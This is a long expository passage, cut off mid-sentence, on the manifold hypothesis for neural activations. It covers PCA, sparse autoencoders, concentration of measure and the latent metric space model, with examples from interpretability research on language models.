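# Do Noisy High-Dimensional Neural Activations Lie Near Low-Dimensional Manifolds?

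## What does it mean for activations to lie near a low-dimensional manifold?

An artificial neural network processes an input in stages called layers, and each layer represents the input as a list of numbers called an *activation*. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one activation per token at every layer (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). Each activation usually contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. Neuroscientists get similar lists by recording many neurons at once, where each list describes the activity at one moment and has one entry per neuron. A list of $p$ numbers is a point in $p$-dimensional space, so $n$ activations form a *point cloud*.

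The manifold hypothesis is a claim about the shape of such clouds, originally made about data in general. Cayton (2005), in *Algorithms for manifold learning*, wrote that "the dimensionality of many data sets is only artificially high". Each data point may consist of thousands of measurements, but a few parameters can describe it, and the points are samples from a low-dimensional manifold in the high-dimensional space. One of Cayton's examples is a video of a person turning their head. Each frame has as many dimensions as pixels, but little changes between frames except the angle of the head.

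A *manifold* is a set that looks like ordinary $d$-dimensional space near each of its points. Up close, a curve looks like a straight line and the surface of a sphere looks like a plane. Formally, every point has a neighbourhood that maps continuously onto a piece of $d$-dimensional space, with a continuous inverse. The overall shape can be a loop, a rolled-up sheet or the surface of a doughnut. A figure of eight is not a manifold, because four arms meet at the crossing, where a line would have only two.

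### Seventy-two photographs of a car

*Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, 2025) illustrates the idea with 72 greyscale photographs of a car, taken every 5 degrees as the camera moved around a circle. Each photograph has 384 × 288 pixels, so it is a point in 110,592-dimensional space. At least intuitively, the camera's position explains the differences between the photographs.

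They examined this cloud with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which a point cloud varies most. PCA usually starts by subtracting the average point from every point. If the rows of a matrix $X$ hold the centred points, PCA then finds the vector $v$ of length 1 that maximises $v^\top X^\top X v$, the spread of the points along $v$. This vector is the eigenvector of $X^\top X$ with the largest eigenvalue, which equals that spread. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Keeping only the leading components projects the cloud onto a flat subspace. For points on a tilted plane in three dimensions, PCA returns two directions that span the plane and a third with no variance.

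For the car, the first 20 components account for 91.5% of the variance. A plot of the first three shows the photographs spaced roughly evenly along a somewhat bent and twisted loop, even though PCA did not use the camera angles.

The loop is better evidence than the figure of 20, since 72 photographs can span at most 72 linear dimensions, however many pixels each has. Whiteley and colleagues split the photographs into halves and kept 11 components, the number whose projection brought one half closest to the other. They then applied persistent homology, which counts the connected pieces and holes in a cloud of points and records the range of distance scales over which each persists. They found one connected piece and one long-lasting loop. Distances along that loop were also proportional to distances around the camera's circle.

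### Ambient, linear and intrinsic dimension

We can count the dimensions of the photographs in three ways. The *ambient* dimension is 110,592, the number of values in each point. The *linear* dimension is about 11, the number of perpendicular directions needed to approximate the points with reasonable accuracy. The *intrinsic* dimension is 1, because a single number, the angle, fixes a position on the loop.

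Neuroscientists have argued at length over whether brain activity is low-dimensional, and Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, attributes much of the disagreement to people using one word for all of these quantities. Perich gives the example of a sheet of paper folded into an origami crane. The crane takes up three dimensions, but the sheet is still two-dimensional, and reading the print on it requires unfolding it. Recordings of more than a hundred grid cells, neurons in the rat's entorhinal cortex that take part in navigation, show the same gap. Their activity mostly occupied about six linear dimensions, and within those six it lay on the surface of a doughnut, which has intrinsic dimension 2.

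Linear dimension can exceed intrinsic dimension by any amount. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives an example that maps each number $z$ between 0 and 1 to a point with coordinates proportional to $1, z, z^2, \dots, z^m$, plus one more coordinate that keeps the point at length 1. These points form a curve of intrinsic dimension 1, because $z$ alone determines each point, but the smallest linear subspace containing the curve has $m+2$ dimensions.

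A curve bent like this might be useful to a network. Much of what one layer passes to the next consists of weighted sums of coordinates, and a weighted sum of powers of $z$ is a polynomial in $z$. A single linear step can therefore compute any polynomial up to degree $m$ from the bent curve, but only a rescaled and shifted $z$ from a straight segment.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found a curve of this general kind in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which tracks how many characters have passed since the last line break. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of the variance among them. A linear regression on the activations still predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so linear regression can predict a quantity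 well even when the network represents it along a curve.

PCA measures only linear dimension. Cayton gives the example of the "swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. The sheet has intrinsic dimension 2, but PCA cannot recover that dimension. Estimators of intrinsic dimension often work from small neighbourhoods instead, where a curved surface is nearly flat. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) compares eight estimators.

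### Sparse autoencoders

PCA describes every point with the same few directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and picks a different handful for each activation. It is itself a small neural network, which researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. For an activation $x$ it computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW + b), \qquad \hat{x} = hD + c.$$

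The matrix $D$ is the dictionary. Each of its rows is one direction, called an *atom*, and there are far more atoms than the activation has coordinates. The list $h$ holds one weight per atom. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a fixed offset $c$ plus a sum of atoms with weights that are never negative. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $D$ and $c$ to make the following quantity small on average over the point cloud:

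$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the weights, $\lVert h \rVert_1$, multiplied by $\alpha$. Using an atom is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Raising $\alpha$ leaves fewer atoms in use and makes the reconstruction worse. Designers usually fix every atom's length at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the weights and lengthening the atoms to match. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest weights.

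The design rests on *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly, and can do so because any one input involves few of the concepts. If that is right, and if each concept has a single direction, an SAE should recover those directions as its atoms, but whether it does is unsettled. *Math for AI safety* (2026) raises the possibility that an SAE instead imposes a new coordinate system that merely makes activations easier to describe. Classical theory guarantees a unique dictionary when the weights are exactly sparse and the combinations of atoms are well spread, but concepts in a real network tend to occur together, which violates those conditions.

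### What "near" can mean

Real activations would not sit exactly on a manifold. Suppose each activation is a point on a manifold plus random noise, which is independent in every coordinate and has standard deviation $\sigma$. The latent metric space model, a statistical model that Whiteley and colleagues propose to explain why manifolds appear, treats noise similarly. As an example, take $p = 10{,}000$ coordinates and $\sigma = 1$, with noise-free coordinates that also have a typical size of 1.

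If "near" means a small distance in the full space, this cloud is far from the manifold. The squared noise adds up over the coordinates to $p\sigma^2 = 10{,}000$, so each activation lies about 100 units from its noise-free position, which is itself only about 100 units from the origin. No other part of a manifold that spans few linear dimensions is much closer to the activation. Adding coordinates does not make the noise relatively smaller, because both distances grow as $\sqrt{p}$.

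"Near" can also mean a small distance after projection by PCA. Suppose the manifold spans 11 linear dimensions and the noise spreads evenly over all 10,000. Projecting onto the right 11 leaves noise of length about $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.3$ against a signal of length 100. PCA has to estimate those directions from the noisy points, which makes the projection somewhat less accurate. Whiteley and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the signal and the noise, the largest error across all points still shrinks to zero, relative to the scale of the data and up to a rotation, as the sample size grows and the number of coordinates grows faster.

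The remaining meaning concerns pairs of points and needs no projection. The inner product of two activations is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and the inner products of all pairs determine every length and angle in the cloud. For two different activations, the noise adds positive and negative terms that largely cancel, so the inner product divided by $p$ is within a few hundredths of its noise-free value in this example. The inner product of an activation with itself, also divided by $p$, increases by $\sigma^2$ because the squared noise terms do not cancel. Every squared distance between two points, divided by $p$, therefore increases by nearly the same amount, $2\sigma^2$. The order of near and far neighbours mostly survives, so the cloud can reproduce the manifold's geometry even though every point is far from the manifold.

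Whiteley and colleagues' results concern projected distances and inner products. They give no reason to expect small distances in the full space, so finding large distances there does not refute the theory.

Even once "near" is defined, the hypothesis can be trivial, because any finite set of points lies exactly on some smooth curve. Joining the points and rounding off the corners produces one, and this works as well for 72 points of pure noise as for the 72 photographs. The hypothesis is informative only if it specifies a dimension, a limit on how sharply the manifold may bend, and a scale. The photographs form a loop only at intermediate scales. At scales finer than the gap between neighbouring camera positions they are 72 isolated points, and from far enough away they are a single blob. The limit on bending makes prediction possible. A photograph from 2.5 degrees should land on the short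 arc between the pictures at 0 and 5 degrees, whereas a curve drawn through random points doesn't help predict where the next point will fall.

Researchers who study language models use "manifold" more loosely than the strict definition. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit that they use the term partly by convention and partly out of hope. They mean curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, and they leave open whether these structures meet the strict definition.

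### All activations, or one concept?

The manifold hypothesis for neural networks can refer to two different claims. The first is that a layer's activations over every kind of input all lie near one low-dimensional manifold. The second is that the part of the activation that encodes a single concept traces a curve or surface, called a *concept manifold*, as the value of that concept changes. For example, the part that encodes the day of the year would trace a loop. Modell and colleagues' examples of colours, dates and years are all evidence for the second claim.

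The claims come apart if activations are sums. Bhalla and colleagues write an activation as

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i),$$

where $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the input, $m_i$ is a position on the manifold of concept $i$, and $f_i$ places that manifold in the activation space. They offer this as a working model and do not assert that networks obey it. Suppose, though, that it holds, and that a passage of text involves twenty concepts, each with its own curve and each free to vary independently. The activations for such passages then generally have twenty intrinsic dimensions. Another passage brings in a different set of concepts, perhaps thirty of them. The whole cloud becomes a patchwork of pieces with different dimensions that meet and cross, and it has no single low dimension even though every concept in it does. Nor could a whole cloud of three intrinsic dimensions accommodate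 twenty concepts that vary independently. A handsome loop for the days of the week is therefore very weak evidence about the cloud as a whole.

The difference matters to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes from its activations, because many of their methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, that each concept corresponds to one direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law. Researchers often steer a model by adding a multiple of one direction to its activations. Bhalla and colleagues point out that if the manifold is curved, this pushes the activations off it instead of along it. Reading SAE atoms one at a time can also obscure a curve, because the curve may be split among many atoms. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the character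 count appears as ten features, each active over its own range of counts. Gurnee and colleagues call the general proliferation of small pieces a "complexity tax" that describing the curve would reduce. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the broader complaint that methods which split activations into single directions don't explain how those directions are arranged.

Researchers could hope to describe every activation in a layer with the same few coordinates if the whole-cloud claim were true. If only the single-concept claim is true, they have to recover each concept's manifold separately from sums in which many manifolds overlap, without a list of the concepts to look for.

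## Why would high-dimensional data concentrate near a manifold at all?

The statistical explanation starts from *concentration of measure*, the tendency of a quantity built from many small random contributions to stay close to its expected value. For example, if $p$ independent terms each have variance $v$, their average has variance $v/p$, so it typically differs from its expected value by about $\sqrt{v/p}$. The share of heads in tosses of a fair coin has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for 100 tosses and half a point for 10,000.

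The variance of the average still shrinks if the terms depend on each other a little. It equals the sum of the covariances over all $p^2$ pairs of terms (counting each term paired with itself), divided by $p^2$. If each term correlates with only a few others, the number of pairs that contribute grows like $p$, so the variance shrinks like $1/p$. But if every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the variance stays above $0.1v$ however many terms there are.

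This matters for geometry because inner products, squared lengths and squared distances in $p$-dimensional space, divided by $p$, are all averages with one term per coordinate. When $p$ is large and the terms depend on each other only weakly, these averages are usually close to their expected values, so the shape of a point cloud is nearly deterministic. Whether that shape contains a manifold depends on the expected values.

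### Independent points form a simplex

*Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data* (Hall, Marron and Neeman, 2005) describes the geometry of independent random points in high dimensions. Suppose each point has $p$ coordinates, and every coordinate of every point is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. The squared length of a point is a sum of $p$ squares, each with expected value 1, so the length is about $\sqrt{p}$, with an error that does not grow with $p$. The inner product of two points has expected value 0, so the angle between them is about 90 degrees, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{p}$. By Pythagoras, any two points are about $\sqrt{2p}$ apart.

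Three such points form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. More points form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional figure whose corners are all the same distance apart. Hall and colleagues drew ten samples of three points each in 2, 20, 200 and 20,000 dimensions, and rotated each triangle into a common position. In 2 dimensions the points looked random. In 20 they were already fairly near the corners of an equilateral triangle, and in 20,000 they were almost exactly at the corners. Nearly all the randomness that remains in high dimensions is in the simplex's orientation.

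The result does not require normally distributed data. Hall and colleagues assumed bounded fourth moments, an average variance per coordinate that approaches a constant as $p$ grows, and correlations that fade as coordinates get further apart in the list. Ahn, Marron and colleagues (2007), in *The high-dimension, low-sample-size geometric representation holds under mild conditions*, objected that this fading makes the coordinates almost independent, and obtained an equivalent result from weaker assumptions.

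Points at the corners of a regular simplex don't form a useful manifold. Each point is equally far from all the others, so none has near neighbours, and a curve through them could visit them in any order. Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *How high is 'high'?*, call this limiting geometry "rather degenerate" and point out that it is incompatible with the manifold hypothesis. Concentration of measure can therefore explain manifolds only if the expected inner products differ from pair to pair.

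Hall and colleagues' extension to two populations suggests the start of an answer. Let both populations have variance $\sigma^2$ per coordinate, and let $\mu^2$ be the squared difference between their means, averaged over the coordinates. The squared distance between two points, divided by $p$, is close to $2\sigma^2$ if they come from the same population and $2\sigma^2 + \mu^2$ if they come from different ones. The noise adds the same constant in both cases, so the difference between the means can still be detected. If the means formed a continuous curve instead of just two points, the distances between noisy points could preserve the curve's shape in the same way.

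### A model with shared functions

The latent metric space model supplies such a family. (The 2025 preprint calls it the "Latent Metric Space model", while the abstract that Whiteley and colleagues published with the journal version in March 2026 has "Latent Metric Model".) It writes coordinate $j$ of data point $i$ as

$$Y_{ij} = X_j(Z_i) + \sigma E_{ij}.$$

Here $Z_i$ is a hidden value for data point $i$, drawn independently for each point from a latent space $Z$. This space must have a notion of distance and be compact, which for a set in ordinary space means it is bounded and includes its edges. For each coordinate $j$, $X_j$ is a random function on the latent space. The $E_{ij}$ are noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. The latent values, the functions and the noise are independent of each other.

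For the photographs of the car, $Z_i$ is the camera's angle in photograph $i$, and $X_j$ gives the brightness of pixel $j$ as a function of that angle. For a layer of a network, $Z_i$ might be the day of the year that the $i$-th text mentions, and $X_j$ the value of coordinate $j$ as a function of that day. In both cases the functions are fixed, because there was only one car and a trained network has only one set of weights. Treating them as random assumes that they differ enough from one another for an average over coordinates to behave like an average over random draws. This assumption could fail for a trained network, because training could make many coordinates respond in related ways.

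The model differs from the simplex case because all the data points share the same functions. Two photographs from neighbouring angles have similar brightness in almost every pixel, so their inner product is large. Once the functions are fixed, every coordinate of a data point depends on the same $Z_i$, so correlations between coordinates need not fade, however far apart they are in the list, and Hall and colleagues' conditions fail. If every $X_j$ is zero, only the noise remains and the simplex geometry returns.

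### From correlations to a curve

A small example helps with the rest of the construction. Let the latent space be a circle, with angles $\theta$ spread uniformly around it, and let

$$X_j(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\left(A_j\cos\theta + B_j\sin\theta + C_j\cos 2\theta + D_j\sin 2\theta\right),$$

where $A_j$, $B_j$, $C_j$ and $D_j$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each coordinate of the data is then a different wavy function of the angle.

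The *mean correlation kernel* measures how similar the coordinates are, on average, at two latent values:

$$f(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \mathbb{E}\left[X_j(z)X_j(z')\right].$$

In the example, the kernel is $f(\theta,\theta') = \tfrac12\cos(\theta-\theta') + \tfrac12\cos 2(\theta-\theta')$. It equals 1 when the angles coincide and 0 when they are half a turn apart. This kernel is an unknown property of the process that generated the data, unlike the kernels that analysts choose for many statistical methods.

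If each expectation in the sum varies continuously with $z$ and $z'$, Mercer's theorem splits the kernel into a sum of products:

$$f(z,z') = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \lambda_k\, u_k(z)\, u_k(z').$$

The numbers $\lambda_k$ are positive and listed in decreasing order. The functions $u_k$ are orthonormal, which means that $u_k^2$ averages 1 over the distribution of latent values and the product of two different $u_k$ averages 0. Finding the $\lambda_k$ and $u_k$ is the counterpart, for functions, of finding the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix. The number of terms, $r$, is the correlation rank and can be infinite.

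The *feature map* collects the pieces into one vector, $\varphi(z) = \left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,u_1(z), \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,u_2(z), \dots\right)$. By construction the inner product of $\varphi(z)$ and $\varphi(z')$ is exactly $f(z,z')$. As $z$ moves through the latent space, $\varphi(z)$ traces out a set $M$, and this is the manifold in the theory. In the example there are four terms, each with $\lambda_k = \tfrac14$, and

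$$\varphi(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos2\theta,\ \sin2\theta\right).$$

So $M$ is a closed curve of intrinsic dimension 1 that spans four linear dimensions.

This curve is an abstract object and the data lie somewhere else, in $p$ dimensions. The example shows how the two connect. $X_j(\theta)$ is the inner product of $\varphi(\theta)$ with the random vector $(A_j, B_j, C_j, D_j)$, so each coordinate of the data is a random weighted sum of the same four numbers. Whiteley and colleagues prove that something similar holds in general, however nonlinear the functions $X_j$ are:

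$$Y_i = \sqrt{p}\,W\varphi(Z_i) + \sigma E_i,$$

where $W$ is a random matrix with $p$ rows and $r$ columns, and the expected value of $W^\top W$ is the identity matrix. The data are noisy random projections of points on $M$. Wang (2025), in *Proposer of the vote of thanks to Whiteley et al*, compares this with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a classical result that a random linear map into enough dimensions nearly preserves the distances within a finite set of points.

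### Why the data reveal the curve

The inner product of two data points, divided by $p$, expands into a sum of averages:

$$\frac{\langle Y_i, Y_j\rangle}{p} = \frac1p\sum_k X_k(Z_i)X_k(Z_j) + \frac{\sigma}{p}\sum_k \left[X_k(Z_i)E_{jk} + X_k(Z_j)E_{ik}\right] + \frac{\sigma^2}{p}\sum_k E_{ik}E_{jk}.$$

Hold the two latent values fixed. The average that involves only the functions has expected value $f(Z_i,Z_j)$, by the definition of the kernel, and this equals $\langle\varphi(Z_i),\varphi(Z_j)\rangle$. The average that mixes functions with noise has expected value 0, because the noise has mean 0 and is independent of the functions. The average that involves only noise has expected value 0 for two different data points. For a data point paired with itself, every term is a square with expected value 1. If all the averages concentrate, then for large $p$

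$$\frac{\langle Y_i, Y_j\rangle}{p} \approx \langle\varphi(Z_i),\varphi(Z_j)\rangle + \begin{cases}\sigma^2 & \text{if } i=j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is the core of the argument. Inner products between data points reproduce those between points on $M$, and with them its geometry.

The averages concentrate if the functions belonging to different coordinates depend only weakly on each other, and if both the functions and the noise have bounded fourth moments. Whiteley and colleagues show that, under these conditions, the probability that the error for any given pair exceeds $\delta$ is at most a constant divided by $\delta^2 p$.

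Weak dependence is essential here. Suppose that all $p$ coordinates were copies of one function $X_1$. The average over functions would then equal $X_1(Z_i)X_1(Z_j)$ for every $p$ and would not approach the kernel. The noise-free data would lie on a straight line, and the loop in the example would collapse into a segment traced back and forth. Adding more copies would help average out the noise but would provide no other information.

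Suppose $p = 4096$, $\sigma = 0.5$, and every $\varphi(z)$ on the manifold has length 1. The noise-free part of a data point then has length about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, and the noise has length about $0.5 \times 64 = 32$. As in the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, the raw points are far from a copy of $M$ in the full space, but inside any fixed 10-dimensional subspace the noise has length only about $0.5\times\sqrt{10} \approx 1.6$.

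Two data points with the same latent value differ only in their noise, yet they are about 45 units apart. Their inner product divided by $p$ is about 1, and each squared length divided by $p$ is about $1 + 0.25$, so the cosine of the angle between them is about $1/1.25 = 0.8$. Sansford and colleagues' general rule is that when $\varphi(z)$ has the same length everywhere, noise multiplies the cosine between any two data points by the same factor, here 0.8. A noise-free cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.4, and a pair at right angles stays at right angles. Noise therefore changes how two pairs rank by cosine only if their cosines are close enough for random error to swap them. With Gaussian functions and noise, that error is typically below 0.02 for 4096 coordinates.

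### A circle in 3, 8 and 20 dimensions

Sansford and colleagues simulated the effect with much smaller numbers. They placed 1,000 latent values evenly around a circle and used Gaussian random functions, with noise of variance 0.02 in each coordinate. Their feature map sends the point $(z_1, z_2)$ on the circle, apart from an overall factor of $\sqrt p$, to

$$\left(z_1,\ \tfrac{2}{\pi}\sin\tfrac{\pi z_2}{2},\ \tfrac{2}{\pi}\cos\tfrac{\pi z_2}{2}\right).$$

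This is the curve you get by drawing a circle on a sheet of paper and wrapping the paper halfway around a cylinder. It has intrinsic dimension 1 and spans three linear dimensions. Sansford and colleagues generated data with 3, 8 and 20 coordinates and plotted the leading three directions of a singular value decomposition, here equivalent to PCA without subtracting the mean. The bent circle emerged as the number of coordinates grew.

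Even the largest case had fifty times as many points as coordinates, so the effect does not require $p$ to exceed $n$. More surprisingly, 20 coordinates are enough, even though an average of 20 terms has errors of roughly $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 22%. That many are enough because every point passes through the same matrix $W$, so an imperfect $W$ stretches or squeezes the whole curve rather than scattering the points independently.

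Without noise, a squeezed loop is still a loop. If the kernel has finite rank $r$ and the functions are Gaussian, the columns of $W$ are linearly independent once $p \geq r$, so the noise-free data already have the topology of $M$. Concentration of measure therefore doesn't create the loop. Extra coordinates bring the loop's proportions closer to those of $M$ and make the noise small relative to the loop.

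### When the manifold has the topology of the latent space

Researchers usually study $M$ as a stand-in for the latent space. The two have the same topology if $\varphi$ is a *homeomorphism*, a one-to-one correspondence that is continuous in both directions. A homeomorphism can bend and stretch a space, but it preserves the number of separate pieces, loops and cavities.

The definition of the kernel gives

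$$\lVert\varphi(z)-\varphi(z')\rVert^2 = \frac1p\sum_{j=1}^p \mathbb{E}\left[\,|X_j(z)-X_j(z')|^2\,\right].$$

Two latent values therefore map to the same point of $M$ only if no coordinate distinguishes them. Whiteley and colleagues prove that $\varphi$ is a homeomorphism exactly when, for any two different latent values, some coordinate distinguishes them. Continuity of the kernel makes $\varphi$ continuous, and compactness of the latent space makes the inverse of $\varphi$ continuous.

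The example fails this test if it loses its $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ terms. The remaining functions repeat every half turn, so $\theta$ and $\theta + 180°$ give the same data point, and the data go twice round a smaller circle. Photographs of a plain box that looks identical from opposite sides would also repeat every half turn. If just one pair of different angles gave the same data point, the loop would touch itself there and form a figure of eight, which is not a manifold.

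One coordinate that separates two latent values is enough in theory but not in practice, because the squared distance on $M$ is an average over all $p$ coordinates, and a difference in one coordinate out of 10,000 barely changes it. Hall and colleagues describe a corresponding failure in classifying points from two populations. If only a fixed number of coordinates distinguish the populations as $p$ grows, $\mu$ goes to zero and standard classifiers eventually assign every new point to the same population. A concept that affects only a few coordinates of a layer would be similarly hard to see in the overall shape of the cloud.

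The theorem applies to any compact latent space, and some of these are not manifolds. Whiteley and colleagues analysed the activity of 5,821 genes in 5,000 cells from planarians, a type of flatworm whose stem cells develop into every adult cell type. The natural latent space for these cells is a branching family tree, which is not a manifold at its branch points, although they still call $M$ a manifold. After reducing the data to 14 dimensions with PCA, they linked each cell to its nearest neighbours and then removed links until only a tree remained. If the cells lie near a tree, this should barely lengthen the shortest paths between them. The paths lengthened much less than they did for points scattered uniformly over a sphere. Almost any structured data would show less lengthening than uniform scatter, but the branches also grouped related cell types together, even though the analysis had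 not used the cell types.

If the latent space is a few separate values, $M$ is a few separate points and the data form clusters. The model would therefore describe activations in clusters or trees just as well as activations on smooth curves.

### When distances survive too

A homeomorphism can stretch one part of a circle and compress another. An isometry cannot, because it preserves distances measured along shortest paths. Whiteley and colleagues find an isometry, up to one overall scale factor, when the kernel is *locally stationary*. This means that for nearby latent values in ordinary Euclidean space the kernel depends only on the distance between them, so $f(z,z') = g(\lVert z-z'\rVert^2)$ for some smooth function $g$ with $g'(0) < 0$. The reason takes one line:

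$$\lVert\varphi(z)-\varphi(z')\rVert^2 = 2g(0) - 2g(\lVert z-z'\rVert^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,\lVert z-z'\rVert^2.$$

Mapping the latent space to $M$ multiplies the length of every short step by the same factor, $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its short steps, so the map multiplies the length of every path by that factor too.

In the four-term example the factor is $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$. Straight-line distance, however, doesn't always increase with the angle between two points. Points on $M$ half a turn apart are 1.41 apart in a straight line, while points about 104 degrees apart are 1.77 apart, because the curve bends back on itself. Anyone who judged the latent space by straight-line distances between activations would get the order of nearby angles right but the order of distant ones wrong.

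Whiteley and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated torus, the surface of a doughnut, with 4,000 latent points and the kernel $\exp(-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2)$, for which the predicted factor is $\sqrt2$. Path lengths on $M$ closely match $\sqrt2$ times those on the torus, but plots of the leading nine dimensions of $M$, three at a time, look nothing like a doughnut. The overall shape in a PCA plot is therefore a poor guide to the latent space, even when the theory's conditions hold perfectly.

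Real data can break local stationarity. In another of their examples, each data point records daily temperatures over 1,450 days in one of 265 towns and cities, mostly in Europe. If correlations in temperature depended only on distance, shortest paths through the data would follow direct routes on the map, and around central Europe they roughly do. But the shortest path from Tallinn to Tripoli goes through Sweden, Norway, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France and Spain, then back through France to Italy. Whiteley and colleagues suggest that mountains and seas might disturb the correlations along the direct route, but did not test this.

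*Alberto Bordino and Olga Klopp's contribution to the Discussion* proposes another cause. The coordinates might respond much more strongly to some directions of $\varphi$ than to others, and PCA would then recover a stretched copy of the intended manifold. Bordino and Klopp rescale the PCA coordinates so that the cloud spreads equally in every direction, then set every point to length 1. With this change, the path from Tallinn to Tripoli runs closer to the geographical one.

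The correction undoes the stretching only if the unstretched manifold spreads equally in all its linear dimensions. In the coordinates from Mercer's theorem, the spread in direction $k$ is $\lambda_k$, so all the $\lambda_k$ would have to be equal, but those of a smooth kernel usually fall quickly. Bordino and Klopp ask how sensitive the procedure is to this assumption. Whatever the rescaling, the stretched manifold is also a valid $M$ for a slightly different kernel. One path looked better than the other because of the map of Europe, and researchers who study a network's activations often have no such map.

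### What the model assumes and what it derives

In *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data*, the first version of their work, Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2022) stressed that the manifold is "not an axiomatic starting point" but follows from plausible statistical assumptions. Wang similarly writes that geometry is "not assumed but induced by the correlation structure". This is right about the shape of $M$, which comes from the kernel, but not about its dimension. When $\varphi$ is a homeomorphism, $M$ has the same topological dimension as the latent space, so a one-dimensional latent space gives a curve and a 300-dimensional one gives a 300-dimensional $M$. The low dimension is therefore assumed in the choice of latent space, and the derived result is that high-dimensional data will reveal it.

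The derivation is still useful because it shows that a circle can remain recognizable after passing through thousands of unrelated nonlinear functions with added noise. The model also explains why PCA, a linear method, works on curved data. Keeping only the leading $s$ coordinates of $\varphi$ leaves an average squared error equal to the sum of the remaining $\lambda_k$, and for smooth kernels that sum quickly becomes small as $s$ grows. So when the latent space is low-dimensional and the kernel is smooth, there is reason to expect the data to have a modest linear dimension.

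Whiteley and colleagues presented the paper at an online discussion meeting of the Royal Statistical Society on 8 October 2025. The society's journal published the discussion contributions and then, on 20 March 2026, the *Authors reply to the Discussion of 'Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis'* (Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, 2026). Wang, who proposed the vote of thanks, asked whether the model is a mechanism that explains manifolds or mainly a flexible way to represent data, and whether data can test any part of it.

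The model's generality is relevant to Wang's question about mechanism. Whiteley and colleagues compare the model with a theorem that David Aldous proved in 1981. The theorem applies to any infinite table of random numbers whose distribution stays the same when its rows or columns are reordered. Each entry in such a table has the same distribution as some function of four numbers: one for the whole table, one for the row, one for the column and one for that entry alone. The latent metric space model has nearly the same form, except that it adds the noise to the signal. It therefore covers a very wide range of data.

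In Aldous's theorem, the row's hidden value is always a single number between 0 and 1. This doesn't prove that all such data are one-dimensional, because the function can be highly discontinuous. One real number can store twenty others by interleaving their digits, and a sufficiently discontinuous function can recover them. The latent metric space model rules this out by requiring the correlations to vary continuously, and without that requirement its account of dimension would have no content.

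So the model by itself is closer to a representation than to a mechanism. It becomes a mechanism when someone can identify the latent space on independent grounds and argue that the coordinates vary continuously over it, as with the camera angles. Data can also test the model in such cases, because the known angles predict a loop with particular spacings.

*Andrew Gelman’s contribution to the discussion* questions the whole search for simple structure. Statisticians sometimes defend a "bet on sparsity", the assumption that only a few parameters matter, on the grounds that if many do, no method could recover the truth without a huge amount of data. Gelman replies that in social science no effect is exactly zero and the truth is a continuous mix of effects, with no discrete structure to recover. Sparse models can still be worth using, since they are often faster to compute, easier to understand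 and more stable.

Sparsity and low latent dimension are different properties. In the four-term example, every coordinate depends on the angle and nothing is sparse. But the same doubt applies to low latent dimension. A layer's activations might reflect thousands of influences, most of them weak but none negligible, and a low-dimensional manifold could then be a convenient summary of the data without being what generated it. That convenience is a good reason to fit such a manifold, but it isn't evidence that the activations lie near one.

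This argument supports the claim about single concepts better than the claim about all of a layer's inputs. For a single concept such as the day of the year, a one-dimensional latent space is a reasonable guess, because we know its values and which ones are neighbours. If a layer's coordinates vary continuously and diversely with the day, the model predicts a loop. For all the inputs to a layer, the latent space would have to contain everything the layer represents about a text, and nothing in the model makes that space low-dimensional.

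## How much noise does the argument allow, and how many dimensions and samples does it need?

Each layer of a trained network has a fixed number of coordinates, $p$, but a researcher can usually collect as many activations, $n$, as they like. A layer with 4096 coordinates might supply 1,000 activations or 1,000,000, so a useful theory has to cover both cases. Two theorems about the latent metric space model have very different requirements. The theorem on PCA requires $p$ to be much larger than $n$, which rules out most point clouds from language models. A later theorem on inner products requires only that a certain count of dimensions be much larger than the logarithm of $n$.

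### How accurately PCA recovers the manifold

Let $\zeta_i$ be the list of PCA scores for data point $i$, meaning its coordinates along the leading $r$ principal components, where $r$ is the correlation rank. Whiteley and colleagues prove that some rotation $Q$ (possibly combined with a reflection), the same for every point, gives

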